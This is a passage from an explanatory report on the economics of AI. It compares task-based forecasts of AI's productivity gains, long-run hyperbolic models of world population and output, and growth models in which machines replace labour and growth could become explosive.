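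The 50 per cent figure has the best support. Aghion and Bunel point out that Acemoglu's 23 per cent figure depends on AI getting no cheaper for a decade. If computing costs fall by 22 per cent a year, as they did in the years before the study, firms could profitably automate about half of the exposed computer vision tasks within ten years. Acemoglu replies that cheaper chips do not reduce the cost of programming and data, so the total cost falls more slowly.

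The 60 per cent figure is weaker because it is not a share of GDP and comes from a study that compared AI with the abilities jobs require instead of rating individual tasks. Such a broad measure probably includes much work that AI speeds up only slightly, so a 40 per cent saving on all of it is generous. Aghion and Bunel's estimates range from 0.07 points a year, using the lowest value for each input, to 1.24, using the highest. They also estimated AI's effect by comparing it with electricity and computers, which gave 0.8 to 1.3 points.

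Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) at the OECD made two other changes in *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*. They replaced the profitable share with a forecast of how many firms will use AI in their core business. Based on how electricity, computers and mobile phones spread, they put this at 30 to 60 per cent of US firms by 2034. They also assumed that AI saves 30 per cent of all costs in exposed tasks, not just labour costs, an assumption that alone nearly doubles the result. They reasoned that a worker who finishes sooner also frees a computer and an office.

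Filippucci and colleagues estimate that AI will add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points to annual labour productivity growth in the United States and Britain, and 0.2 to 0.8 points in Italy and Japan. Much of the difference comes from the countries' mix of industries. AI could speed up 50 to 80 per cent of tasks in fields such as finance and software, but only about 10 to 30 per cent in farming, mining and construction. The five most exposed sectors make up about a quarter of the US economy and about 15 per cent of Japan's, Italy's and Germany's.

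The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, kept Acemoglu's 23 per cent but used a larger exposed share. According to Cunningham, it assumed that AI could substantially affect 40 per cent of GDP and would eventually be profitable in about 10 per cent of GDP. Labour savings start at about 25 per cent and rise to 40 per cent over several decades. The group's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) projects that TFP and GDP will be 1.5 per cent higher by 2035 than they would be without AI. AI's largest annual contribution is 0.2 percentage points, in 2032.

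Goldman Sachs's figure of 1.5 points a year is the highest of this group, but it covers a different period. In *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth*, Briggs and Kodnani (2023) estimated the gain over the ten years after firms have widely adopted AI. In the nearer term, they expected AI to add only 0.4 points to US growth by 2034, according to Goldman Sachs's *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027*.

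They estimated that AI could do up to a quarter of current work and that automation would raise productivity by 15 per cent over about ten years, equivalent to a rise of about 9 per cent in TFP. If the whole gain came from that quarter of work, automation would save 36 per cent of the work's total cost, or about two-thirds of its labour cost.

The table compares the inputs and results. Its last column converts labour productivity to TFP on the assumption, as before, that labour receives 60 per cent of national income.

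| Estimate | Work exposed to AI | Use of AI in exposed work | Saving where firms use AI | Published result | TFP, points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 14.4% of all costs | TFP up 0.66% in ten years | 0.07 |
| Acemoglu, with hard tasks | 20% | 23% | 14.4% (easy) or 3.7% (hard) of all costs | TFP up 0.53% in ten years | 0.05 |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | 40% of GDP | 23% eventually | 25% of labour costs, rising to 40% | TFP up 1.5% by 2035 | 0.15 |
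| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 23% of all costs | TFP growth up 0.68 points a year | 0.68 |
| Filippucci and colleagues, US | 10–80%, depending on sector | 30–60% of firms by 2034 | 30% of all costs | labour productivity growth up 0.4–1.3 points a year | 0.2–0.8 |
| Goldman Sachs, after wide adoption | 25% of work automated | included in the 25% | about 36% of all costs, as calculated above | labour productivity growth up 1.5 points a year | 0.9 |

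Most of the disagreement is about how much of the economy AI will affect. This share ranges from 4.6 per cent of GDP in Acemoglu's estimate to 30 per cent in Aghion and Bunel's, while the average saving varies by a factor of about two and a half. There is also less evidence for forecasts near 1 point a year than the number of them suggests. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements, for example, found that AI would make GDP almost 30 per cent larger after ten years, but Cunningham notes that they assumed productivity growth of 1.5 points a year, citing Goldman Sachs and one other forecast.

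Jonathan Haskel, an economist at Imperial College London, provides a more independent check. He and his co-authors extrapolated past trends in investment in software and other intangibles, such as research and data. Their central estimate is that AI will add as much as 1 percentage point to annual labour productivity growth in the United States and about 0.3 points in Europe, according to MS2Discovery's *Distinguished Visiting Speaker AI as an Innovation*.

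### Which inputs are out of date

The exposure ratings and cost savings describe AI as it was in 2023 or earlier. In the *Supplemental Appendix to "Aggregate Productivity Gains from AI"*, Filippucci, Gal and Schief list seven studies of how much AI speeds up work. None used data from after December 2023, and the customer service experiment took place in 2020 and 2021, before the release of ChatGPT. The average gain was 37 per cent, or 31 per cent without the three studies of programming.

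The appendix also notes that economists average such results inconsistently, combining gains measured in different ways. Acemoglu's 14 per cent for customer service is an increase in output per hour, while his 40 per cent for writing is a reduction in time. A worker who needs 40 per cent less time can produce 67 per cent more per hour. After converting all seven results to output per hour, Filippucci and colleagues obtain an average gain of 57 per cent. But output per hour overstates the benefit to a firm that needs no more documents than before, which saves 40 per cent of the labour cost, as Acemoglu assumed.

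*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) reports experiments with consulting, data analysis and management tasks, in which each year of progress in AI models reduced completion time by a further 8 per cent. Extrapolating this trend for ten years gives a productivity gain of about 20 per cent, about thirty times Acemoglu's estimate. Even if AI could do, at no cost, all the tasks he counts as exposed to it, the saving would be only about 11 per cent of GDP. A gain of 20 per cent therefore requires a larger share of exposed tasks or a large increase in demand for the work AI makes cheaper.

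Putting the 8 per cent trend into Acemoglu's formula gives a more cautious update. If AI saves 27 per cent of labour time at first and the remaining time falls by 8 per cent a year, the saving reaches 68 per cent after ten years. The gain in TFP rises from 0.66 to 1.7 per cent. If firms can also use AI profitably in half of the exposed tasks, the gain becomes 3.7 per cent, or nearly 0.4 points a year. This is more than five times the published estimate, even with the exposed share still at 20 per cent. However, the trend comes from experiments with a limited set of tasks, and it may not continue for a decade or apply equally to whole firms.

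The OECD economists' estimates have also risen. In 2024, *Miracle or Myth?* put AI's contribution to TFP growth at 0.25 to 0.6 points a year. *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Productivity*, a review by Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025), gave 0.3 to 0.7 points for the United States. *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026) covers 65 US industries and gives estimates of up to 0.9 points. On current evidence, a few tenths of a point a year is a more reasonable result from this method than Acemoglu's 0.07.

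### New tasks, better AI and faster research

The usual calculation adds up AI's savings on work that people already do. It leaves out new products and occupations, later improvements in AI, and any increase in the pace of research, so it yields a higher level of output but not a higher long-run growth rate. In the Penn Wharton Budget Model's projection, for example, AI makes output 1.5 per cent higher by 2035 and 3.7 per cent higher by 2075, but most of the extra growth comes early.

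Acemoglu accepts that new tasks and products were important to the gains from electricity and the internet. He leaves them out of his estimate partly because they are hard to measure and partly because he thinks AI companies concentrate on automation and on making money from personal data. In MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*, he says that nobody yet knows where new tasks for people will come from. He also warns that some new activities could increase GDP and still make people worse off. He estimates very roughly that manipulative uses of AI, such as addictive social media, could add 2 per cent to GDP while reducing welfare by the equivalent of 0.72 per cent of consumption.

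Acemoglu excludes gains from faster science because he considers large effects unlikely within ten years. The economist Tyler Cowen objected that this makes him "the prisoner of his own assumptions". Cowen wrote that if many of the gains arrive between the tenth and fifteenth years, the paper is misleading even if its wording is defensible. Aghion and Bunel also leave out research, but they say their estimate may therefore be a lower bound. They think AI that helps produce ideas would raise the growth rate permanently.

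Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek assumed in 2023 that AI would make cognitive workers 30 per cent more productive and that their work makes up 60 per cent of the economy, which gives a gain of 18 per cent over ten years. They also added 1 percentage point to annual growth for faster innovation. According to Cunningham, output in this scenario nearly doubles in 20 years, compared with a rise of 33 per cent in their baseline. The extra point is an assumption, so the scenario shows the possible effect of faster innovation but is not evidence that innovation will speed up.

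Defenders of the method answer that a ten-year forecast can reasonably ignore effects that take longer. For example, laboratories have to test a new material, and firms then need time to invest in making it. Economists at the IMF who applied Acemoglu's method to Europe limited their forecast to five years because the method does not capture long-term changes. The delay between research and production is a good reason to leave out most of the benefits of faster research, but a weaker reason to assume that AI itself will not improve, since a firm that already uses AI can switch to a better model much faster than it can rebuild a factory.

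The choice of baseline can also make AI's contribution look too large. In an abstract for the 2026 meeting of the American Economic Association, economists argue that generative AI could speed up research as well as production. But they say it will raise productivity growth only if it contributes more than earlier information technology, including machine learning, whose effects are already part of the trend. Some of the savings in a task-by-task estimate may therefore replace gains that older software would have provided.

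Even with more generous inputs, the method cannot produce explosive growth from the tasks Acemoglu counts as exposed to AI. If AI did all of them at no cost, it would add only about 1 percentage point a year to TFP growth for a decade. Growth of 10 or 30 per cent a year would require machines to take over much of the remaining work or to speed up invention greatly.

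## The argument from ten thousand years of accelerating growth

Forecasts of growth near 2 per cent rest on about 150 years of data. Over much longer periods, growth has accelerated. World population grew by 0.037 per cent a year from 10,000 BC to the year 1, by 0.073 per cent a year from then until 1600, and by 2 per cent a year in the 1960s, as Kremer showed in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). If this longer record is the better guide, the steady growth of recent generations may be a pause in that acceleration.

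### A forecast of infinite population

The best-known version of the argument began partly as a joke. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted a hyperbola to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. Their equation was

population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

On the fitted curve, population reaches infinity at 2026.87 (13 November 2026), with a margin of error of 5.5 years. Because the exponent is almost 1, population doubles each time the remaining time before that date halves. The curve typically differed from the 24 population estimates by about 7 per cent.

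Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth. Von Foerster and his co-authors, who were electrical engineers, thought people might be different because they communicate and cooperate, so a larger population can improve its own living conditions. They did not expect the population to become infinite. Yakovenko (2025) reports in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* that they used the date to argue for halving the birth rate, and that the exact day was von Foerster's birthday.

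The table compares the curve with later population figures, which come from Kremer up to 1990 and from Yakovenko for 2023.

| Year | Curve, billions | Actual population, billions |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2023 | 47 | 8.1 |

Willms reports in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026* that population was still ahead of the curve in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. But it was already growing too slowly to stay ahead, having grown by 1.8 per cent a year in the 1980s while the curve rose by 2.4 per cent. The birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960, as IBTimes UK reported in *Another Doomsday?* (2026). Von Foerster and his co-authors had called for roughly this cut, though they expected it to require a deliberate system of control. The curve had fitted almost 2,000 years of data and gave good forecasts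 for about 35 years, but by 2023, three years before the predicted date, the world had only about a sixth as many people as the curve gives.

### More people, more ideas

Kremer offered an economic explanation for the acceleration. The cost of making an invention doesn't depend on how many people use it, and one person's use of an idea doesn't stop others from using it. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something, a population twice as large produces twice as many inventions, and everyone in it can benefit from each one.

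The other half of the explanation comes from Thomas Malthus, who argued that population grows until it reaches the limit of its food supply. Better farming methods raise income for a while, more children survive, and the extra people share the same land until income falls back to its old level. In Kremer's model,

income per person = A / P^v

where A is technology, P is population and v is land's share of output. If v is one-third, doubling A supports eight times as many people at the same income. More generally, population grows 1/v times as fast as technology. Since technology grows in proportion to the number of potential inventors, the two assumptions together give

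growth rate of population = (c / v) · P

where c measures how much each person adds to technology. This is the hyperbolic equation with B equal to 1, so a population twice as large grows twice as fast in percentage terms.

Kremer also allowed for research getting harder. In the earlier notation, with λ equal to 1, B becomes 1 − βv. If β is 3.1, as Bloom and colleagues estimated for the modern United States, and land's share v is one-third, B is about zero and growth does not accelerate. But Kremer calls one-third a generous figure, and if land's share is one-tenth, B is 0.69. Growth can therefore accelerate even as ideas become harder to find, provided that a shortage of land does not hold back population too much.

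Kremer tested the model on 37 periods since one million BC. Annual population growth was about half a percentage point faster for each additional billion people, and the fitted line passed close to zero growth at zero population, as the simple model predicts. Starting in 200 BC instead gave almost the same result, as did two of three other sets of population estimates. The third gave a steeper line. This is strong evidence of acceleration but weaker evidence about its cause, because population, trade and literacy all increased over the same millennia, and any of them might have sped up invention.

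To separate the effect of population from other influences, Kremer compared regions that had lost contact with one another. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the sea and flooded the land bridges between several parts of the world. If the regions began with similar technology and population densities, the largest had the most inventors and should have advanced fastest. The table shows their condition in about 1500, when European voyages restored contact. The last column gives the predictions of Kremer's model, with its one free parameter set to match the Old World.

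| Region | Land, million km² | Population | People per km² | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 1,200–5,000 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

The regions rank in the same order by technology as by land area. The Americas had cities, farming and elaborate calendars, while mainland Australians lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians lacked the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The inhabitants of Flinders Island, the smallest place in the comparison, died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If technology were unrelated to initial population, the chance of the four regions that remained inhabited falling in this order would be 1 in 24.

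The comparison is ingenious, but it covers only five regions. They also differed in climate and in the plants and animals available for farming, and those differences could have produced a similar ranking. The model's prediction for the Americas is too low by a factor of six. Still, the comparison is the only one of Kremer's tests that does not depend on two quantities rising together over time.

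### Growth in separate eras

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, a 1998 paper by the economist Robin Hanson, describes the same history as a sequence of eras, each with its own constant growth rate. In Hanson's preferred version of the model, world output doubled about every 224,000 years while people lived by hunting and every 909 years under farming, which became dominant around 4900 BC. In the industrial era, output doubles every 6.3 years once that era fully takes over. Growth in each new era is more than a hundred times as fast as in the one before.

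Hanson's model missed the historical figures by 1.7 per cent on average, compared with 10 per cent for the best hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the hyperbola, because Hanson's equation has more adjustable parameters. A hyperbola implies that the growth rate rises as the economy gets larger, whereas Hanson's model keeps it constant within an era. His model is therefore consistent with 150 years of steady growth, and it implies that the next acceleration would come as a jump.

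If the next era is faster than the present one by a similar factor, the world economy will double about every two weeks, multiplying output by 67 million in a year. This estimate rests on only two earlier transitions, and even the figure for the present era, a doubling time of 6.3 years, looks doubtful. It implies growth of almost 12 per cent a year, and in Hanson's model this faster growth becomes dominant around 2020. But world output took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019, as Roodman noted in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020).

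### Roodman's model of world output

The most careful attempt to fit a hyperbola to economic history is Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020). Roodman, who worked for the funding organisation Open Philanthropy, wanted to compare the usual forecasts of slow growth with how much growth rates have changed in the past. He also wanted a model that allowed for chance, so that a plague or an early invention could alter the later course of growth.

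Roodman's data on total world income run from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC to $73.6 trillion in 2019, in 1990 dollars. The first figure is 4 million people multiplied by $400 each, an estimate of subsistence income. Most of the income estimates come from the economic historian Angus Maddison, who produced world figures for the years 1, 1000, 1500 and later dates. To fill the gaps before 1500, Roodman assumed that income per person moved with population. He gave the oldest observations about a third of the weight of modern ones.

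The model is a stochastic differential equation, which describes a quantity that changes continuously and partly at random:

dY = (s · Y^(1+B) + δ · Y) dt + σ · √(Y · Y^(1+B)) dW

Y is world output, and the term with s is the hyperbolic equation. The term with δ allows for steady decay, as when equipment wears out or people forget skills. The last term adds a random shock, dW, at every instant, and σ sets the size of the shocks. Because each shock changes Y, it also changes later growth. Starting from the same output in 10,000 BC, one simulated history takes off by 3000 BC, while others still have not by AD 5000.

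Roodman chose the values of s, B, δ and σ that made the actual figures most probable when each was predicted from the one before. His preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so exponential growth, for which B is zero, fits the data badly. Starting from output in 2019, output reaches infinity by 2047 in half of the model's possible futures, with a 95 per cent confidence range of 16 years either side. The chance that it never reaches infinity is about 1 in 10^69, but this does not account for the possibility that the model is wrong.

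The results vary with the data, but not by much:

| Data | B | Median year of infinity |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred: from 10,000 BC, one figure per decade after 1950 | 0.55 | 2047 |
| From one million BC, one figure per decade after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| From one million BC, annual figures after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
| Preferred, with early output much lower | 0.49 | 2050 |
| Preferred, with early output much higher | 0.62 | 2043 |

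The date is so near partly because the equation starts from the size of the economy and does not use its recent growth rate. On a smooth path with B at 0.55, reaching infinity in 2047 requires growth of about 6.5 per cent in 2019, roughly twice the actual rate. Starting from 3 per cent moves the date to about 2080, even if the feedback is as strong as Roodman estimated.

Roodman takes the model's infinite output in 2047 as a sign that the model has been stretched too far, not as a forecast. He thinks that delays in spreading inventions, limits on energy, or changes in people's behaviour would take effect first. He concludes that an economy whose inputs all feed back on one another is unstable and can collapse as well as explode. When he added natural resources that economic activity uses up, simulated output shot upwards and then fell to zero. He regards AI as the most plausible cause of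 another explosion, but thinks the historical pattern supports a wide range of futures better than it supports any one path.

### What the ancient figures can support

Figures for world population and output in 10,000 BC are rough estimates. Roodman used a measure that puts the possible error in population at 100 per cent for that date, 75 per cent for the year 1 and 25 per cent for 1700. Estimates of income are at least as uncertain. Hanson (2000) relied on a series by the economist Brad De Long, who inferred early incomes from population growth, using a relationship that held between about 1850 and 1950. Roodman rejected that method because it applies a pattern from the industrial age to societies living near subsistence. But his own interpolation shows income per person falling slightly after the Black Death, when historians think incomes in Europe rose.

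Kremer replies that early growth was so slow that even large errors in the population estimates hardly matter. Whether the world had 3 million or 6 million people in 10,000 BC, population grew by only 0.03 to 0.04 per cent a year over the next ten thousand years. Random errors would also tend to hide the pattern, because an estimate that is too low for one date makes the growth that follows look too fast. In the two middling rows at the end of Roodman's table, changing early output by a factor of more than two likewise moves his date by only three or four years.

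These replies are convincing about the overall acceleration but less so about its shape. Many of the figures between the better-known dates are interpolations, and with so few independent observations, a smooth curve and a sudden step can look much the same.

### A smooth curve or a few jumps

The researcher Ben Garfinkel's main criticism, made in 2020, was that one or two jumps in growth, at the beginnings of farming and industry, may explain the record without any smooth acceleration. If so, growth did not rise simply because the economy got larger, and extending a hyperbola into the future has little justification. Another jump could still occur, but forecasters could not use the curve to predict when.

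Some of the best evidence for a jump comes from Roodman's own work. When he fitted the model only to figures up to 1700, actual output in 1820 exceeded that in about 95 per cent of the simulated paths. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even after he added the preceding figures to the fit. The nineteenth century therefore looks like a break with the earlier pattern.

Yakovenko also found a break. In the population data he used, growth was roughly exponential from 10,000 to 3000 BC, with the population tripling about every 3,000 years. Growth then accelerated gradually along a curve that would have reached infinity in the year 3130. Around 1700, the annual increase became about four times as large as on that curve, a change he attributes to industry and fossil fuels. Von Foerster's hyperbola describes only the three centuries after that change.

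Supporters of the hyperbola can point to the gradual acceleration before 1700, which a theory of two jumps does not explain. Kremer found a significant link between population and its growth rate in India by 1600 and in China by 1750, before industrialisation affected either. When he tested for a break in 1800, he found none in the full data but did find one when he left out the years after 1960.

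A sudden rise in living standards does not prove that a new mechanism appeared, either. In *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, Jones (1999) built a single model in which living standards stagnate for thousands of years and then rise rapidly in less than two centuries. Population and technology increase throughout, but for most of the period the gains support a larger population instead of raising living standards.

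The record best fits a mixture of slow acceleration over several thousand years and a distinct jump around the Industrial Revolution. This weakens the case for any particular date more than the case that growth can accelerate. A value of B estimated across both processes describes neither well.

### No acceleration since the 1960s

World population growth peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968. Output growth has held up better, partly because China and other poor countries have been catching up with rich ones, but it has not risen as the hyperbola requires. Roodman's model overestimated every observation since 1990.

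Roodman replies that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of invention. World population fell from 360 million in 1200 to 350 million in 1400, for instance, and then began growing faster than before. Sixty years may seem too short to show that the pattern has ended, given twelve thousand years of history.

But the model measures progress in doublings of output, and recent decades contain more of those than many earlier centuries. Output doubled between 2000 and 2019. With B at 0.55, that doubling should have raised the growth rate by 46 per cent. Growth averaged 3.7 per cent a year over the period, and the IMF expects 3.1 per cent in 2026. The medieval slowdown also had obvious outside causes, the Mongol conquests and the Black Death. Kremer thinks the recent slowdown is different, because population growth has slowed as people have become richer.

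### Richer people, fewer children

Kremer's mechanism requires extra output to lead to extra people, as it did for most of history but no longer does. In the full version of his model, technology eventually improves faster than population can grow, so income per person rises. Beyond a certain income, parents have fewer children, because their time is worth more and they spend more on educating each child. Demographers call this shift to smaller families the demographic transition. In the United States, population growth fell from 2.9 per cent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 per cent in the 2010s, although the country became far richer.

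Part of the feedback survives, since a richer economy can still spend more on research and equipment. Whether this is enough to accelerate growth depends on how hard research is and how many inputs fail to expand with output. If each input keeps a constant share of income, and research spending rises in proportion to output, growth accelerates when

β < 1 / f

where f is the share of income that goes to inputs that do not expand when output does.

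When extra output leads to extra people, the main fixed inputs are land and other natural resources. Roodman's illustrative model gives them a tenth of output, so growth accelerates for any β below 10. Once population stops responding to output, labour is also a fixed input. Its 60 per cent of income raises f to 70 per cent, so growth accelerates only if β is below 1.43. This is lower than the limit of 1.67 given earlier, which left out land. Roodman recalculated Bloom and colleagues' estimate for the modern United States using research spending instead of the number of researchers, and obtained a β of 4.0. At that value, growth accelerates if population responds to output and fades if it does not.

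This is the most damaging objection to projecting the old curve forward, but growth could still become explosive if AI restored the feedback from output to growth. Machines would have to take the place of additional people, as both workers and inventors, and firms would have to be able to build more machines as output grew. With β at 4, growth would accelerate only if f fell below 25 per cent. To bring it down from 70 per cent, machines would have to take over work that now earns three-quarters of all labour income. Roodman's median year of 2047 does not indicate when that might happen, because his equation assumes that the feedback never weakened.

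## What follows if machines can replace most labour

Firms can use part of their output to build more machines, but not more workers. Extra output once led to extra people, and Davidson argues that AI could restore a similar feedback. If machines could do most of the work that people do, a larger economy could pay for more machines, which would make the economy larger still. Growth could then rise far above 2 per cent a year even without new inventions.

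### From diminishing to constant returns

In the standard formula, Y = A · K^α · H^(1−α), extra capital has diminishing returns because hours worked do not increase with it. If the capital share α is 0.4, doubling the capital stock raises output by only 32 per cent and output per machine falls by a third, so investment alone cannot sustain growth.

Now suppose that some of the machines can do the work of people. A firm that doubles both its equipment and its machine workers doubles its output, just as if it had opened a second identical factory. Output is then proportional to capital:

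Y = a · K

Here a is the yearly output from each unit of capital. If people save and invest a share s of output, and a share δ of the capital stock wears out each year, capital grows by s · Y − δ · K. Dividing by K gives the growth rate of capital, and therefore of output:

growth = s · a − δ

Suppose the economy saves 20 per cent of output, capital depreciates by 5 per cent a year, and a, the annual output per unit of capital, is 0.4. Growth is then 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.05, or 3 per cent a year. If a is 1.5 instead, growth is 25 per cent a year and the economy doubles about every three years. Growth of 30 per cent requires a to be 1.75.

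*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) describes *a* as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. The lower value of *a* is close to the current ratio of output to capital in the United States, about $29 trillion to $70 trillion. Constant returns would let growth at that pace continue forever without new technology, but would not make it explosive. Explosive growth would require machines to produce goods worth as much as themselves in well under a year.

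### How cheap a machine worker has to be

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, turned this condition into a price. In their model, AI systems can do the same work as people, labour receives 70 per cent of income, and technology does not improve. Growth exceeds 30 per cent a year if the cost of a machine worker is below

s^(10/7) × $150,000

At a saving rate of 20 per cent, the limit is about $15,000. They estimate that the actual cost is also about that much, assuming that the human brain performs about 10^15 calculations a second and that AI software can match the brain's efficiency. Hardware with that capacity cost about $15,000 in 2023.

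The table shows how growth changes with the assumptions. The values of a for machine workers follow from Erdil and Besiroglu's formula.

| Case | a | Saving | Depreciation | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present US ratio of output to capital | 0.4 | 20% | 5% | 3% |
| Machine worker costs $15,000 | 1.5 | 20% | 5% | 25% |
| The same, but capital wears out quickly | 1.5 | 20% | 30% | 0% |
| The same, with higher saving | 1.5 | 40% | 30% | 30% |
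| Machine worker costs $150,000 | 0.3 | 20% | 5% | 1% |

Erdil and Besiroglu's main calculation ignores depreciation, although they assume that a data-centre chip lasts only three years. They acknowledge that if capital wore out at 30 per cent a year, people would have to save 40 per cent of output, as some East Asian countries have done. They also accept that explosive growth would be unlikely at 2023 prices if the brain performs ten times as many calculations as they assume (the case in the last row).

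Their $15,000 pays for computing and electricity but not for a body. An industrial robot for spot welding costs about $100,000. Adding that to the cost of every machine worker would reduce a to about 0.36 and growth to about 2 per cent a year. Many jobs need no body, and a robot that works day and night can replace more than one person. The price of computing also halves about every two and a half years. Still, explosive growth in this calculation depends on cheap robots as well as capable software.

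The saving rate would probably change too, because machines that copy themselves quickly earn a high return. In Korinek and Suh (2024), *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, households choose how much to save. Once machines can replace labour, consumption eventually grows by

(a − δ − ρ) / η

where ρ is people's impatience and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them. With a at 1.5, depreciation of 5 per cent, impatience of 2 per cent and η at 2, households save half their income and growth exceeds 70 per cent a year. No construction industry could keep up with that. The figure does suggest that a lack of willing savers would not be the main obstacle.

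### How much labour machines have to replace

Davidson took growth models that economists had designed to explain steady modern growth and assumed that capital could replace labour very effectively. Most of the models then predicted explosive growth. In their review, Trammell and Korinek explain why this result is so common. Machines can be imperfect substitutes for people and still be close enough that a shortage of workers no longer limits output. This requires the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour to exceed 1, and they cite evidence that it is now 1 or less.

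Growth would also be rapid, though less so, if machines could build other machines but people were still needed to produce consumer goods and services. In one version of this case, the growth rate of consumption equals the growth rate of capital multiplied by capital's share of income in the consumer sector. If the stock of machines grew by 25 per cent a year and that share were 40 per cent, consumption would grow by 10 per cent a year.

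In any of these cases, growth is exponential if a stays constant. If better technology raises a by 1 per cent a year, the 25 per cent growth rate in the example rises to 28 per cent after ten years and keeps rising, but output does not reach infinity at a finite date. Hyperbolic growth also requires output to feed back into technology, for example through machines that do research.

Trammell and Korinek expect machines to replace most labour eventually, even if the machines never get cheaper, because rising wages will make them worth buying. US capital per worker is about $420,000. With a capital share of 40 per cent, their model implies that firms would gain from building machine workers that cost less than about $640,000 each, if they last as long as other equipment. This threshold is about forty times the price at which growth becomes explosive in Erdil and Besiroglu's model. Firms could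 therefore replace a great many workers before growth rose much.

The data showed no sign of such a change when Trammell and Korinek revised their paper in 2025. Growth was not rising, computers' share of the capital stock was not increasing rapidly, and capital's share of income had risen only modestly.

### Simulating the transition

Korinek and Suh model the years before machines can do everything. They rank tasks by how much computation a machine needs for them, and assume that the limit of what machines can do rises exponentially. In their "business as usual" scenario, some tasks always remain beyond the limit and output grows at about the pace of the past century. In two other scenarios, human work has a maximum complexity, which machines reach after 20 years in one and 5 in the other. Growth in these scenarios becomes about ten times as fast as in business as usual, and wages collapse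 as machines take over the last tasks. AI Frontiers puts the highest growth rate at 18 per cent a year.

The dates in these scenarios are assumptions. Korinek and Suh took them from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who said in May 2023 that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do everything people can, might arrive within 5 to 20 years. Korinek's *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) stresses that the results depend on how complex human work is and how fast AI advances.

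Their model also shows why capable AI is not enough without investment. When the economy has one unit of capital for each unit of labour, full automation only doubles output, because there are few machines to do the extra work. With ten units of capital for each unit of labour, output rises elevenfold. Any further growth has to come from building more machines.

*GATE* (2025) sets out Epoch AI's model, which includes the process that makes AI more capable. Investment buys chips and pays for research into better chips and software. More computing power then lets AI do a larger share of tasks and lets firms run more copies of it. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that world growth in the default simulation may exceed 20 per cent a year when AI can do only 30 per cent of tasks, and that it passes 30 per cent a year when AI can do between 50 and 70 per cent.

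Much of this early growth is a one-time rise in output that happens quickly. If AI did 30 per cent of tasks at negligible cost and the displaced workers moved to other tasks, the default settings imply that the economy's effective supply of labour would rise about 2.5-fold. With labour's share of income at 60 per cent, output would increase by about 70 per cent, even without more buildings and equipment. The annual growth rate depends heavily on how fast AI spreads. It would be 20 per cent if the increase took three years, but less than 3 per cent if it took twenty.

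Potlogea and Ho tried to slow growth in the simulation by assuming that AI companies capture only part of the value of their research, that investors are unsure how far automation can go, and that displaced workers never find other tasks. Growth was still 12 per cent a year when AI could do 40 per cent of tasks, and it became explosive around full automation.

The model's greatest weakness is its forecast of investment, which assumes that a single planner, acting for everyone's benefit, decides how much to spend. In the default simulation, the planner spends $25 trillion on AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output. OpenAI's Stargate, one of the largest real projects, was a $500 billion commitment. The simulated world economy also grows by 23 per cent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. They cannot fully explain why the planner invests so much more than real investors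 do. Real investors may be too cautious, or they may know of obstacles that the model leaves out.

*GATE* lists omissions that bias the results in both directions. The model does not distinguish office work from manual work, so it leaves out the slower progress of robots. It also holds total factor productivity constant, which rules out any gain from faster research. Potlogea and Ho conclude that neither sceptics nor believers have good grounds for confidence. The simulation is better evidence that rapid automation would raise growth sharply than that it will happen.

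Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, treat data rather than computing power as the main constraint. Each time someone performs a task, the work leaves records that AI can use to learn to do the task better. With a fixed stock of capital, automation eventually slows, and people keep doing a long tail of tasks because they remain cheaper than machines. If firms can also build more machines, output in the model becomes infinite at a finite date.

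The difference comes from a feedback between data and capital. More machines produce more output, which yields more data, which makes each machine more productive. In the equation Y = a · K, a therefore rises with output. If a is proportional to Y^B, then s · a has the same form as the growth rate in the simple hyperbolic equation, and growth keeps accelerating for any B above zero. The proof assumes that data never lose their value, that AI can learn every task from enough data, and that no input such as land is in fixed supply.

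A finite date can still be far off. The formula 1/(B · g) gives more than 600 years for an economy that starts with 3 per cent growth and a B of 0.05. Farboodi and colleagues prove that their mechanism can produce an explosion but do not estimate when. They suggest the slow version may describe the shorter run, when supply chains prevent firms from adding computing power quickly.

### What could prevent explosive growth

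Erdil and Besiroglu assess nine objections and judge how likely each is to prevent growth of 30 per cent a year. They rate five "unlikely" to do so, which they define as a 10 to 33 per cent chance, and four "very unlikely", a 1 to 10 per cent chance.

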